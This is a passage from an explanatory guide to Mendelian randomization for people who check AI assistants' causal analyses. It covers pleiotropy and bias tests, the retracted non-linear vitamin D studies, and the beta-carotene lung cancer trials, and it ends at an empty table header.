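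*Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess, 2015) shows that, in a very large sample, the ratio equals the true effect plus an error, which is the variant's direct effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the exposure. Here the error is 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or 0.10. If the variant had moved the nutrient by only 0.05 SD, the same direct effect would have caused an error of 0.20.

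Treating the ratio as the size of an effect requires a fourth assumption, usually that the exposure has the same effect on everyone. When this assumption is doubtful, Skrivankova and colleagues suggest it may be better to report only whether there is an effect.

### Combining several variants

Most exposures have many variants, each with its own Wald ratio. Inverse-variance weighting (IVW) averages the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If two variants have equal standard errors for the outcome, the one that moves the exposure twice as far gets four times the weight. The average is right if every variant is valid, or if their direct effects cancel out. Burgess and colleagues recommend IVW as the main analysis for published GWAS summaries, in a form that widens the interval when the ratios disagree by more than chance would explain.

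IVW and MR-Egger both fit a line to a graph with each variant's effect on the exposure on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. IVW's line must pass through zero, while MR-Egger's can cross the vertical axis at any height. That height, called the intercept, estimates the average direct effect of the variants, and the slope estimates the effect of the exposure. The slope can be right even if every variant is invalid, provided that the direct effects are unrelated to how strongly the variants affect the exposure.

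The weighted median sorts the ratios and takes the middle one by weight. *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2016) shows that in large samples this method gives the right answer if at least half the weight comes from valid variants. A single invalid variant can bias the IVW estimate.

The next table extends the constructed example to five variants, which raise the nutrient by 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 SD. The true effect is 0.10 per SD throughout, the outcome standard errors are equal, and there is no sampling noise.

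| Direct effects on the disease | IVW | MR-Egger | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 for the 0.10 SD variant only | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 for every variant | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| In proportion to each variant's effect on the nutrient | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the direct effects are proportional, all three methods give the same estimate, which is twice the true effect. The MR-Egger intercept is zero, and Cochran's Q, the usual check for disagreement between variants, detects none because every ratio is exactly 0.20. Dropping one variant at a time (a leave-one-out analysis) doesn't change the estimate either. This can happen when all the variants act through a common cause of the exposure and the disease. For example, they might raise body fat, which changes both the nutrient level and the risk of disease. Differences in ancestry can also affect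 all the variants at once, and Burgess and colleagues warn that these methods handle such problems less well than a few stray variants.

The MR-Egger intercept test often misses pleiotropy even when the method's assumptions hold. Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess simulated 25 variants with direct effects on an outcome that the exposure did not affect. As the simulated studies grew from 250 to 1,000 people, the share in which IVW found a false causal effect rose from 29% to 79%, while the share in which the intercept test detected pleiotropy rose only from 9% to 25%. The MR-Egger estimate had a false-positive rate near 5%, but in simulations with a real effect and no pleiotropy, it detected the effect in only 12% to 35% of studies, compared with 50% to 98% for IVW.

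Disagreement between the methods doesn't prove that an effect is absent. In the same paper, IVW gave an odds ratio for coronary disease of 1.055 per mmHg of systolic blood pressure, while MR-Egger gave 1.015 with a p-value of 0.64. Blood pressure does cause heart disease, and MR-Egger's wide confidence interval was compatible with treatment trial results. MR-Egger's estimate can also change depending on which version of each variant the analyst counts, as Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) discuss in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization*. Popular software counts the version that raises the exposure.

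A better test of exclusion is to look for the association in a group where the exposure is rare. Burgess and colleagues describe variants that affect how the body processes alcohol. In East Asia, where women tend not to drink, these variants are associated with blood pressure in men but not in women. If the variants raised blood pressure by some path other than drinking, the association should appear in women too.

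### Strength, direction and location

The F statistic measures how strongly the variants predict the exposure. For one variant, it is roughly (effect on the exposure ÷ standard error)². If the 0.10 SD effect had a standard error of 0.01, F would be 100. Analysts often call an instrument weak when F is below 10, but Skrivankova and colleagues caution that bias can still occur above 10. Variants usually exceed that threshold easily, since any variant that passes the usual GWAS threshold of p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ has an F of about 30 or more in the dataset where it was found. A large F is evidence that the relevance assumption holds, but it is not evidence for independence or exclusion.

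Reverse causation can still affect MR because a GWAS of a nutrient can pick up variants that mainly affect a disease. If a tumour lowers the nutrient level, a variant that causes the tumour will also be associated with the nutrient. Steiger filtering addresses this by dropping any variant that is more strongly associated with the outcome than with the exposure. It can drop or keep the wrong variants if the exposure is measured poorly, and it leaves in variants with a modest second path to the outcome, such as the one in the worked example.

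Analysts can also run MR in both directions, with a separate set of variants for each. Burgess and colleagues cite a study in which variants for longer education predicted short-sightedness, but variants for short-sightedness did not predict education. That suggests schooling affects eyesight rather than the reverse.

Colocalization is a test of whether the exposure and the outcome share a causal variant in one region of the genome. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so one variant might affect a nutrient while its neighbour affects the disease, and each would appear associated with both. For example, variants near the gene *APOE* are associated with both LDL cholesterol and Alzheimer's disease, but Burgess and colleagues report that the two have different causal variants according to colocalization.

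Common colocalization methods usually can't establish that two traits share a variant unless the p-value for each trait is below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. In the worked example, the p-value for the association with disease is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the test could easily be inconclusive. Even a clear positive result would not show that the exclusion assumption holds, because a single variant can affect the exposure and the disease by separate paths.

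### Variants in one gene or across the genome

When the exposure is a protein, cis variants are those in or near the gene that encodes it. To study C-reactive protein, an analyst can use variants around the *CRP* gene or every variant in the genome that predicts the protein's level. The cis variants have a more direct biological link to the protein, so they are less likely to affect the outcome by a path that bypasses it, and reverse causation is also less likely. Researchers often use cis variants to study drug targets for the same reason. For example, variants in *HMGCR*, the gene for the protein that statins block, are more relevant to statins than variants that change LDL cholesterol in other ways.

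The drawback of cis variants is that those in one region tend to be all valid or all invalid, so MR-Egger and the weighted median offer little protection and colocalization is especially useful. The variants also carry overlapping information. Burgess, Butterworth and Thompson (2013), in *Mendelian Randomization Analysis With Multiple Genetic Variants Using Summarized Data*, found that methods that ignore this overlap overstate their precision.

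An overseer should also check what the variants do to the protein's function. Variants in *IL6R* raise the amount of interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal, in the blood but reduce its signalling. An assistant that looked only at the blood level could recommend blocking a protein when the genetic evidence supported activating it, or the reverse.

No gene encodes a vitamin or body weight. Several vitamin D studies have used variants from four gene regions involved in making or processing the vitamin, which is a reasonable compromise. For body weight, analysts have to use variants from across the genome, which increases statistical power but also the chance of pleiotropy.

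### One sample or two

In a one-sample study, the genetic, exposure and outcome data all come from the same people. A two-sample study takes the variants' effects on the exposure from one group and their effects on the outcome from another. Assistants that work from public GWAS results, as MRAgent does, usually run two-sample studies. These are quick and often very large, but they rely on the variants affecting the exposure similarly in both groups. For example, a variant that makes smokers smoke more will have little effect on lung disease in a population where few people smoke.

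Weak instruments cause different errors in the two designs. In one sample, they pull the estimate towards the confounded association that MR was meant to avoid, which can produce false positives, while in two separate samples they pull it towards no effect. If some people are in both samples, the bias falls in between, so an overseer needs to know how many people overlap. Overlap is common because many large GWAS include the same cohorts. The design also affects which methods are suitable. Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, advises against using standard MR-Egger in a single sample.

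In a two-sample study, the analyst must also align the exposure and outcome data so that both give the effect of the same allele (one of a variant's two versions). If they count different alleles, the worked example's 0.02 becomes −0.02 and an odds ratio of 1.22 becomes 0.82, which makes a harmful nutrient look protective. Burgess and colleagues say that such errors have led to corrections and retractions. Some variants look the same on both strands of DNA, and when their two alleles are about equally common, the analyst may have to drop them.

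### The minimum for an assistant's report

The STROBE-MR checklist has 20 items, and *BMC Medicine* "strongly encouraged" authors to use it, according to Au Yeung and Gill (2023) in *Standardizing the reporting of Mendelian randomization studies*. *PLOS Genetics* editors Williams, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *Expectations for papers performing Mendelian randomization analyses* that most of the MR manuscripts they receive do little more than run standard software on public data, and that they almost always reject such manuscripts.

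The table applies the most important items to the worked example. Most come from STROBE-MR. Williams and colleagues add a search for other traits linked to the variants and expect support from a different kind of evidence.

| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Question and plan | Why the nutrient might affect the disease, when the analyst fixed the plan, and how many other pairs the assistant tested |
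| Data | The source, size and ancestry of each GWAS, and the number of people in both |
| Variants | The selection rule and, for each variant, the allele counted, its effects on the nutrient (0.10 SD) and the disease (0.02) with standard errors, and its F statistic |
| Conditions | Reasons to believe relevance, independence and exclusion for this nutrient, including a search for other traits linked to the variants |
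| Main result | The odds ratio of 1.22 (1.11 to 1.35), the size of 1 SD in ordinary units, and the absolute risk where it is relevant |
| Sensitivity checks | Results from every method the assistant ran, including those that disagree, with a plot of the individual variants |
| Direction | Steiger filtering or MR in the reverse direction, where suitable data exist |
| Other evidence | Comparison with non-genetic studies, and support from experiments or other sources |
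| Interpretation | The population and the kind of change studied: here, a lifelong genetic difference and not a course of tablets |
| Data and code | Enough for someone else to repeat the analysis, including software versions and settings |

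## How Mendelian randomization misleads and how that shows

An MR study can include every item in that table and still be wrong, because the main result looks normal in most failures. Signs of a failure usually appear elsewhere, such as in the variants' links to other traits, in how people entered the sample, or in an apparent effect on something the exposure couldn't have changed.

### Pleiotropy and neighbouring variants

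Genetic scores for vitamin D are a clear example of pleiotropy. Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating dose—response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease, stroke*, considered two scores for the vitamin's level in the blood, one using variants in the four gene regions mentioned above and the other using 71 variants from across the genome. The wider score was strongly associated with two blood fats, LDL cholesterol and triglycerides. Any link between that score and heart disease could come from those fats, so Sofianopoulou and colleagues called its estimates unreliable. The four-region score had only small associations with body-mass index and HDL cholesterol, though variants in one of the regions also affect calcium.

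If a search for other traits linked to the variants reveals a second path to the disease, the assistant should repeat the analysis with only the variants whose biological role is known. If the effect appears only with the full set, pleiotropy is a likely explanation.

A neighbouring variant can produce a false result even when the chosen variant has no effect on the disease. In the worked example above, a variant raised a nutrient by 0.10 SD and appeared to raise the log odds of disease by 0.02. Suppose the variant does not affect the disease, but has a correlation of 0.5 with an equally common neighbour that raises the log odds by 0.04. A GWAS tests variants one at a time, so its estimate for the nutrient variant will be 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.02. The Wald ratio is again 0.20 per SD, even though the nutrient does not affect the disease.

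The *APOE* region is a real example, with separate variants for LDL cholesterol and Alzheimer's disease. On a plot of the region, the disease signal may peak at a different variant from the exposure signal, and the exposure variant's link to the disease should disappear once the analyst adjusts for the neighbouring variant. Colocalization is a more formal test of whether the two signals come from the same variant. When a claim rests on a single region, an overseer should treat a missing or inconclusive colocalization result as a gap in the evidence.

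### Ancestry and family effects

The sibling comparison mentioned earlier, called within-family MR, tests whether ancestry or upbringing accounts for a result. The analyst checks whether the sibling who inherited more of the variants that raise the exposure also has more of the outcome.

*Avoiding dynastic, assortative mating, and population stratification biases* (Brumpton, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020) compared MR in unrelated people with MR in siblings. In unrelated people, MR suggested that being taller or thinner led to more education. Both effects shrank sharply among siblings, while the effects of body weight on diabetes and high blood pressure remained. Family background had probably created much of the apparent effect on education.

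A strong social pattern in the exposure is a warning sign, and so is an association between the variants and where participants were born. A within-family analysis needs data on many siblings or on parents and children, so an assistant that has only GWAS results from unrelated people can't run one. If the result has a wide interval that includes both zero and the original estimate, it neither confirms that estimate nor rules it out.

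### Selection into the biobank or a group of patients

The volunteer bias described earlier, which can make variants appear linked to sex, also affects variants that raise common exposures. *Non-linear Mendelian randomization* (Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of about 3.3 million people that found more than 150 regions outside the sex chromosomes associated with being male. One was *FTO*, where the version that raises body weight had an odds ratio of 1.02 for being male.

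Selection can have a much larger effect when an analyst studies only patients. Hamilton and colleagues estimated the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart attacks in UK Biobank. Among statin users, most estimates suggested that higher LDL was protective, which is the opposite of what dozens of trials have found.

In a constructed example, half of a population carries a variant that raises LDL, and half smokes, independently of the variant. Doctors prescribe statins to 5% of people with neither risk factor, 20% of those with one and 35% of those with both. Among statin users, 64% of carriers smoke, compared with 80% of non-carriers, because non-carriers usually had another reason for the prescription. If 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have a heart attack, the rates are 7.1% in carriers and 8.4% in non-carriers. The variant looks protective because carriers on statins are less likely to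 smoke. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. The variant and smoking both make statin use more likely, so selecting people by statin use creates a correlation between them.

The same thing can happen when an assistant adjusts for statin use instead of restricting the sample. Overseers should look for any filter or adjustment based on something the exposure could have influenced, and ask for the result without it. They can also ask whether the variants predict age or sex in the sample, since a valid analysis should find no effect on either.

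### Weak instruments and overlapping samples

If the exposure and outcome data come from the same people, the bias from weak instruments is roughly the confounding bias divided by F, so an F of 10 would leave about a tenth of that bias in the estimate. Overlap also matters when analysts choose variants for their strong associations with the exposure in the same data they analyse, because chance will have exaggerated some of those associations.

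Wang and Morrison (2026), in *Widespread genetic effect heterogeneity impacts bias and power in nonlinear Mendelian randomization*, analysed alcohol in UK Biobank using variant effects from a study of over 940,000 people, about 300,000 of whom were also in UK Biobank. Hamilton and colleagues avoided this overlap for body-mass index by using a GWAS without UK Biobank participants. An overseer can compare the cohorts in the two datasets and ask for a version that leaves out any shared cohort.

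An instrument that is strong in the whole sample may be weak in part of it. Sofianopoulou and colleagues' genetic score explained 4.7% of the variation in vitamin D among 333,002 UK Biobank participants, which gives an F-statistic of about 16,000. The score had a much smaller effect in people with low vitamin D levels, so an overseer should ask for the F-statistic in the group the claim is about.

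### Exposures that genes cannot stand for

Mendelian randomization assumes that changing an exposure through a gene has the same effects as changing it through the environment. Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025), in *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, call this gene–environment equivalence and say that examining it quickly exposes badly conceived studies. The assumption is plausible for LDL cholesterol, which a gene and a drug can lower in similar ways, but much less plausible for a liking for cheese.

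The variants that a GWAS of food preferences finds may affect education or body weight, which then affect what people eat or what they report eating. People whose genes make them heavier may switch to diet drinks, for example, and MR could then wrongly suggest that the drinks cause diabetes. *Using genetic variation to disentangle the complex relationship between food intake and health outcomes* (Pirastu et al., 2022) found that using variants linked to diet through other traits reintroduced biases like those in ordinary observational studies.

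To check such a claim, an overseer can ask how each variant would change what someone eats. There is a good answer for the variants that let adults digest milk. If the only answer is that the variant passed a significance threshold, the analysis shouldn't support advice about the food. The software won't flag this problem automatically. Hemani and colleagues warn that automated tools make it trivial to run analyses that look technically valid but are scientifically meaningless.

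A related problem with proteins is that the variant may change the measurement instead of the exposure. Laboratories often measure a protein with an antibody or a similar molecule that sticks to one part of it. A variant that alters the shape of that part can weaken the binding, so carriers with a normal amount of the protein appear to have less. Karusheva, Ratcliff and colleagues (2022) describe such a variant in *The Common H202D Variant in GDF-15*. It can distort measurements of GDF-15, a hormone involved in appetite, without changing how the hormone works.

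If such a variant is the instrument, MR may wrongly suggest that the protein has no effect on the disease, because carriers with normal amounts of it will have a normal risk of disease. If the variant affects the disease in some other way, MR may wrongly attribute that effect to the protein and could even get the direction wrong. A variant is suspect if it changes the protein's sequence, or if it is close to and correlated with a variant that does. The analyst can check whether a second assay, which binds elsewhere on the protein, gives the same result, and can repeat the analysis without the suspect variants.

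### The vitamin D retraction

Conventional MR studies have mostly found that vitamin D has no effect on heart disease. But they estimate an average effect across the population, which could hide a benefit for people who are deficient in vitamin D. Non-linear MR is meant to detect such benefits by estimating the effect separately at different levels of the exposure.

On 27 October 2021, *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* published a non-linear Mendelian randomization study that seemed to find an effect of vitamin D on mortality among people with low levels. Below 25 nmol/L, every extra 10 nmol/L of genetically predicted vitamin D went with 31% lower odds of death. *Non-linear Mendelian randomization analyses support a role for vitamin D deficiency* (Zhou, Selvanayagam and Hyppönen, 2022) reported that the risk of cardiovascular disease fell steeply as vitamin D rose to about 50 nmol/L.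 It predicted that correcting levels below that point would prevent 4.4% of cases.

The simplest way to do such an analysis would be to sort people into bands by measured vitamin D and run MR in each. That creates collider bias, as with the statin users. A person whose level is low despite level-raising variants probably has some other reason for it, such as an illness that keeps them indoors. In the lowest band, carriers would therefore be sicker than non-carriers.

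Both papers used the residual method to get round this. The analyst estimates how much the variants raise vitamin D on average, subtracts that amount from carriers' measured levels, and sorts everyone into bands by the resulting level. If the variants raise every carrier's level by the same amount, this is the level each person would have had without them, so carriers and non-carriers in the same band are comparable.

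But the variants don't raise everyone's level equally. Burgess (2023), in *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates*, found that their estimated effect was five times as large in the highest tenth of UK Biobank participants as in the lowest. (Burgess had helped to develop the residual method and was an author of the 2021 paper.)

In a constructed example, a variant raises vitamin D by 20%, and vitamin D has no effect on survival. Frail people die sooner, and they also have lower vitamin D because they go outdoors less. The average level without the variant is 50 nmol/L, so the average boost is 10, and the analyst subtracts 10 from every carrier's measured level. A carrier who would have had a level of 28 without the variant gains only 5.6, so the analyst reduces their measured level of 33.6 to 23.6. If the lowest band ends at 25, it includes this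 carrier but not a non-carrier with the same underlying level of 28.

The lowest band therefore includes non-carriers with underlying levels up to 25 and carriers with underlying levels up to about 29. Suppose it has 1,000 non-carriers, 12% of whom die, and 1,000 carriers just like them. It also has 500 carriers from the 25-to-29 range, who are slightly healthier and die at a rate of 8%. The death rate is then 12% for non-carriers and 10.7% for carriers, so the vitamin appears to prevent deaths among people with low levels even though it has no effect.

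The residual method also makes the faulty assumption hard to detect. Because the analyst subtracted 10 from every carrier, a carrier and a non-carrier with the same adjusted level always differ by exactly 10 in measured level. The variants will therefore seem to have a similar effect on the measured level in most bands, whatever their real effect. Burgess noticed that the estimates in the vitamin D data were "suspiciously similar".

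To make ten bands with the doubly-ranked method, the analyst sorts everyone by genetic score and divides them into groups of ten people with nearly equal scores. The person with the lowest vitamin D in each group goes into the first band, the next lowest into the second, and so on. The variants' effect on vitamin D can now differ between people, as long as people with the same score would keep the same vitamin D ranking if their shared score changed.

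Burgess reanalysed deaths in the lowest tenth of UK Biobank with both methods. Repeating the residual method on a logarithmic scale, where the variants' effect is closer to constant, removed about half of the apparent benefit.

| Method | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) | Change in vitamin D |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.81) | 10 nmol/L higher |
| Residual, logarithmic scale | 0.86 (0.73 to 1.01) | 40% higher, or about 10 nmol/L in this group |
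| Doubly-ranked | 0.97 (0.75 to 1.25) | 10 nmol/L higher |

An overseer could have found other signs of trouble without knowing the theory. The genetic score was not associated with lung function, blood sugar or LDL cholesterol in the whole sample, but it was within several of the residual method's bands. The original results were also inconsistent. For cardiovascular deaths, every band's estimate pointed towards benefit, but the overall estimate, which should be an average of them, pointed slightly towards harm.

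According to the journal's notice, *Retraction and republication* (2024), authors and readers alerted the editors to the problem on 30 November 2022. The journal published letters about it two weeks later and an expression of concern in July 2023, then retracted the paper and published a corrected version. The new analysis by Sofianopoulou and colleagues covered 386,406 people in four studies, including 27,885 who died. The odds ratios for a 10 nmol/L higher genetically predicted level were 0.98 for coronary heart disease, 1.01 for stroke and 0.99 for death, all compatible with no effect. None of the ten bands showed a clear association.

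Sofianopoulou and colleagues conclude that large benefits from long-term, low-dose supplements are unlikely, even for people with low levels. That is reasonable, but the interval for the lowest band in the table includes 25% lower odds of death. The analysis also covered only middle-aged people of European ancestry, and people with darker skin tend to have lower vitamin D levels.

The *European Heart Journal* retracted Zhou, Selvanayagam and Hyppönen's paper on 13 February 2025. The paper's PubMed abstract still ends with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase cardiovascular risk, and the retraction appears below it, in a list of publication types. An assistant that reads only the text of abstracts could cite the paper as sound evidence, so an overseer should check every key paper's retraction status. In August 2025 the same journal retracted and replaced a letter criticizing such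 studies, so critics' papers need checking too. Flawed non-linear MR results like the retracted paper's have already entered clinical guidelines, according to Hemani and colleagues.

### Testing the method on age and sex

Hamilton and colleagues used age and sex as negative controls in UK Biobank, because no vitamin can change either. Conventional MR estimated vitamin D's effect on both to be close to zero. But the residual method implied that vitamin D made people in several bands older. The doubly-ranked method mostly passed the test on age but implied that vitamin D made people in the upper bands more likely to be male.

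The newer, doubly-ranked method did worse with other exposures. For LDL cholesterol, it estimated an effect on age of 5.7 years per mmol/L in one band. For heart attacks, trials suggest that lowering LDL helps somewhat more when it starts high, but the method found the largest effect in people whose LDL was already low. Hamilton and colleagues called for a pause in publishing results from either method.

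Burgess (2024), in *Towards more reliable non-linear Mendelian randomization investigations*, replies that the problem may come from the data, because UK Biobank's volunteer bias could differ between bands. The associations with age and sex were much weaker in HUNT, a Norwegian study in which about 70% of those invited took part. Burgess also points out that the LDL analysis, like the trials, found that lowering LDL helps at every level, and differed from them only in the shape of the curve. But conventional MR already shows that lowering LDL helps, and non-linear MR is supposed to add the shape.

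The two sides also disagree about an analysis, co-written by Burgess, of triglycerides and cancer deaths. It gave an odds ratio of 2.57 in the lowest band and 0.56 in the next. Hamilton and colleagues couldn't reproduce these results. They also found that only 37% of people in the lowest band were still in it when UK Biobank measured them again about two years later. Burgess says that two odd results among more than 100 are not unexpected. But the confidence interval for the 2.57 implies a p-value of about 1 in 50,000, so chance is a poor explanation. Burgess argues more convincingly that the doubly-ranked method can give very different answers after tiny changes to the sample, and that analysts should average over many slightly altered versions of it.

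Some researchers dispute the test itself. Wade, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in undertaking non-linear Mendelian randomization*, used negative controls to criticize their own earlier finding of a J-shaped link between body-mass index and mortality. Critics objected that sex is related to body-mass index and so isn't a proper negative control. Wade, Timpson and colleagues (2024), in their *Response to* the critics, accept that the term "negative control" may have been unhelpful. Whatever the test is called, an estimate that body weight changes a person's sex is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the sorting or the selection of volunteers caused the error.

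Wang and Morrison offer a more general explanation. They show that variation in genetic effects between people can bias both ways of forming bands, and they found strong evidence of such variation in UK Biobank for body-mass index, vitamin D and alcohol. Two-stage least squares, which doesn't use bands, is robust to this variation but is often too imprecise to show the shape of an effect. They conclude that non-linear MR isn't yet practically useful. For now, an overseer shouldn't accept "it works in people with low levels" on the basis of non-linear MR alone, and should at least ask for the results on age and sex in every band.

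### An attempt to falsify the conditions

Guo and colleagues' study of 1,077 variants in UK Biobank, described above, shows how hard it is to judge an MR analysis by statistical tests alone. Their test adds up shares that cannot total more than 100% if the instrument conditions hold. No single variant had a total above 51%. The combined scores had totals of 55% for vitamin D, 102% for triglycerides, 105% for HDL cholesterol, 111% for alcohol, 125% for C-reactive protein and 150% for LDL cholesterol. Adjusting for ancestry made little difference.

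Guo and colleagues then compared their own test with two common tests for pleiotropy. The MR-Egger intercept flagged C-reactive protein, triglycerides and HDL cholesterol but missed alcohol and LDL cholesterol. MR-PRESSO, which detects variants that don't fit the overall pattern, flagged everything except vitamin D, according to the results section, though the discussion contradicts itself about LDL cholesterol. When they treated the variants for each exposure as a joint set instead of adding them into a score, all six exposures failed their test, including vitamin D. That may partly be chance, because very few people share any particular combination of variants.

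LDL cholesterol had the worst total, yet trials support its MR result more firmly than that of any other exposure. Evidently, violating a condition doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, though it may distort the size of the effect. Vitamin D had the best record, yet the retracted papers were about vitamin D. Their error arose when analysts divided the sample, and a test on the whole sample could not have detected it.

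### The dispute over the method's worth

Arguments about MR predate the vitamin D papers. In 2020, Davey Smith, Holmes and colleagues answered critics who thought the method received too much attention and who disputed its findings on alcohol and heart disease (*Mendel’s laws, Mendelian randomization and causal inference in observational data*). More recently, some of the harshest criticism has come from people who developed the method.

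Stender, Gellert-Kristensen and Davey Smith (2024), in *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings*, write that "MR has run off the rails". They blame mass-produced two-sample studies and complicated new methods that nobody has tested properly. They want journals to reject the two-sample studies when no other evidence supports them. They also report that the spurious vitamin D papers received about ten times as many citations as conventional MR papers that found no effect.

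They still defend the basic method. MR findings matched the results of trials of statins and PCSK9 inhibitors, and correctly predicted that raising vitamin D or HDL cholesterol would do little. These well-known successes are impressive, but they are too few to show how often MR is wrong about an obscure pair of traits. Davey Smith, who co-wrote the first full account of MR, declares a "considerable intellectual investment" in it.

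McKeigue (2025), in *Contribution of incorrect statistical methods to the excess of false-positive results*, disagrees about the cause and argues that producing studies in bulk wouldn't produce bad results if the statistics were correct. In a sample of 40 papers, 30 reported support for a causal effect. Of those, 25 used a form of inverse-variance weighting that assumes no variant has a direct effect on the outcome, and 27 used the weighted median. McKeigue says that popular software calculates the weighted median's standard error incorrectly, which makes results look more certain than they are. A third technique, used in 15 papers, drops variants that don't fit and then ignores the uncertainty this creates.

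McKeigue estimates that about 4,000 papers have relied on tests like these. Their conclusions aren't necessarily false, since a faulty test can still give the right answer. An overseer can already act on the criticism by asking which version of each test the assistant ran and whether the result survives a threshold stricter than p < 0.05.

McKeigue's alternative method estimates every variant's direct effect along with the exposure's effect, assuming that most direct effects are close to zero. McKeigue says that two-sample MR, used correctly, can establish causes even "without other supporting evidence". This is the sharpest disagreement with Stender and colleagues. The claim depends on the variants' direct effects being unrelated to their effects on the exposure. That assumption fails when, for example, all the variants act through body fat, as in the earlier table where every method gave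 twice the true effect. McKeigue accepts this and says fixing it usually requires data on individuals, which assistants working from public summaries don't have. The method also needs at least 20 independent variants for adequate power, so it can't be used for many protein studies that rely on a single gene.

In their *Nature Genetics* review, *Challenges and future directions for Mendelian randomization*, Sanderson, Levin and colleagues (2026) take a position closer to Stender and colleagues'. They find that MR studies don't make full use of the data and techniques already available for checking their assumptions. They also argue that progress will depend on combining MR with evidence from molecules, cells, animals and natural experiments. Better statistics would reduce the false positives McKeigue describes, but they can't establish that a food preference is a meaningful exposure or that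 an assay measured the right protein. An overseer needs evidence from outside the GWAS data to answer those questions, and for nutrients that often includes randomized trials.

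## What happened when nutrient associations were tested in trials

Researchers have tested many promising nutrients in large randomized trials, so an overseer can look up how earlier claims of the same kind turned out. Most of the supplements did little against the diseases they were tested on. Folic acid was highly effective at preventing neural tube defects, while beta-carotene raised smokers' risk of lung cancer.

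### Beta-carotene

The body can turn beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, into vitamin A. *Can dietary beta-carotene materially reduce human cancer rates?* (1981) noted that people who ate more of it had less cancer, and that controlled trials could test whether it was truly protective. Later cohorts mostly showed the same pattern. *Association of Dietary Vitamin A and β-Carotene Intake* pooled prospective studies, which record diet before anyone falls ill, and found a 13% lower risk of lung cancer at the highest intakes (risk ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.96). But a pooled analysis of seven North American cohorts found no link with beta-carotene, according to Natural Products Insider's *Carotenoids and Lung Cancer Risk* (2004).

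The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene trial (ATBC) enrolled 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69 in south-western Finland. Researchers randomly assigned each man to 20 mg of beta-carotene a day, 50 mg of vitamin E, both, or a placebo, and followed the men for five to eight years. This factorial design let one trial test both supplements, because half the men took beta-carotene and an overlapping half took vitamin E. *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) reports 18% more lung cancer (95% confidence interval 3% to 36%) and 8% more deaths (1% to 16%) among the men who took beta-carotene than among those who did not.

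CARET, an American trial, gave either placebo or 30 mg of beta-carotene plus a large dose of vitamin A to 18,314 people at high risk of lung cancer, mainly smokers, former smokers and men who had worked with asbestos. *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* (1996) reports that the researchers stopped the treatment 21 months early because the treated group had 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths. In the planned analysis, which gave less weight to cancers in the first two years, the risk ratio was 1.36 (1.07 to 1.73). CARET couldn't show which ingredient was responsible, but ATBC had tested beta-carotene separately.

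An assistant with only the cohort estimate of 0.87 would have predicted about 4 fewer lung cancers per 1,000 men taking beta-carotene. ATBC recorded 876 lung cancers, and an 18% increase implies about 474 among the men on beta-carotene and 402 among the rest, or 5 extra cases per 1,000 men. If a million similar smokers had taken the tablets for as long, about 5,000 more of them would have developed lung cancer.

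Genetic data might not have prevented the mistake. *Investigating Causal Associations of Circulating Micronutrients Concentrations*, an MR study published long after the trials, suggests that higher blood levels of beta-carotene reduce lung cancer risk. An assistant that treated agreement between cohorts and MR as confirmation would have recommended the tablets with more confidence.

The cohort and genetic results might be right about ordinary blood levels. The tablets in ATBC and CARET raised levels to about ten times those from a typical diet, according to *Carotenoids and Markers of Oxidative Stress*. Two other trials raised blood levels less and found no harm. One of them, the Physicians' Health Study, gave American doctors 50 mg of beta-carotene every other day for about 13 years. *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for preformed vitamin A* gives the trial's risk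 ratio for lung cancer as 0.9 (0.7 to 1.2). But only 11% of the doctors smoked and only 178 developed lung cancer, so the trial could easily have missed a rise among smokers.

The other was the Heart Protection Study, which used the same daily dose as ATBC, 20 mg. The daily dose therefore can't be the whole explanation, and smoking and blood level probably both matter. *From laboratory to clinic* describes one proposed mechanism, in which beta-carotene switches from preventing oxidation to promoting it in smokers' lungs. The same review calls the harm independent of dose, but the doses it cites, 20 to 30 mg a day, cover too narrow a range to establish that.

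The encouraging associations are still in the literature. *Lycopene, Carotenoids, and Retinoids in Cancer Chemoprevention*, a review from July 2026, cites several cohorts in which people with more beta-carotene had less lung cancer, and then describes the CARET trial. An assistant that searches only for associations could find the cohort studies and miss the trial.

### The other nutrients

The other well-known trials cover a range of people and doses:

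- **HOPE** gave vitamin E to people with vascular disease or diabetes, and **HOPE-2** gave similar people B vitamins to lower homocysteine, an amino acid that tends to be high in people who later have heart attacks.
- **SELECT** gave about 35,500 men vitamin E, selenium, both or neither, in the hope of preventing prostate cancer.
- **VITAL** tested 2,000 units of vitamin D a day and 1 g of omega-3 fats in 25,871 Americans, and **D-Health** gave older Australians 60,000 units of vitamin D once a month.
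- **REDUCE-IT** and **STRENGTH** each gave 4 g of omega-3 a day to people at high risk of heart disease who were already taking statins.
- **COSMOS** tested a daily multivitamin and a cocoa extract in 21,442 older Americans.

The first vitamin E comparison in the table comes from ATBC alone. The trade publication HBW Insight reports that men with high blood levels of vitamin E at the start of the study went on to have 19% less lung cancer. The figures below are risk, hazard or odds ratios, so a number below 1 means less disease among people with more of the nutrient (or, in the homocysteine row, less homocysteine).

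| Nutrient | Cohort estimate | Genetic estimate | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
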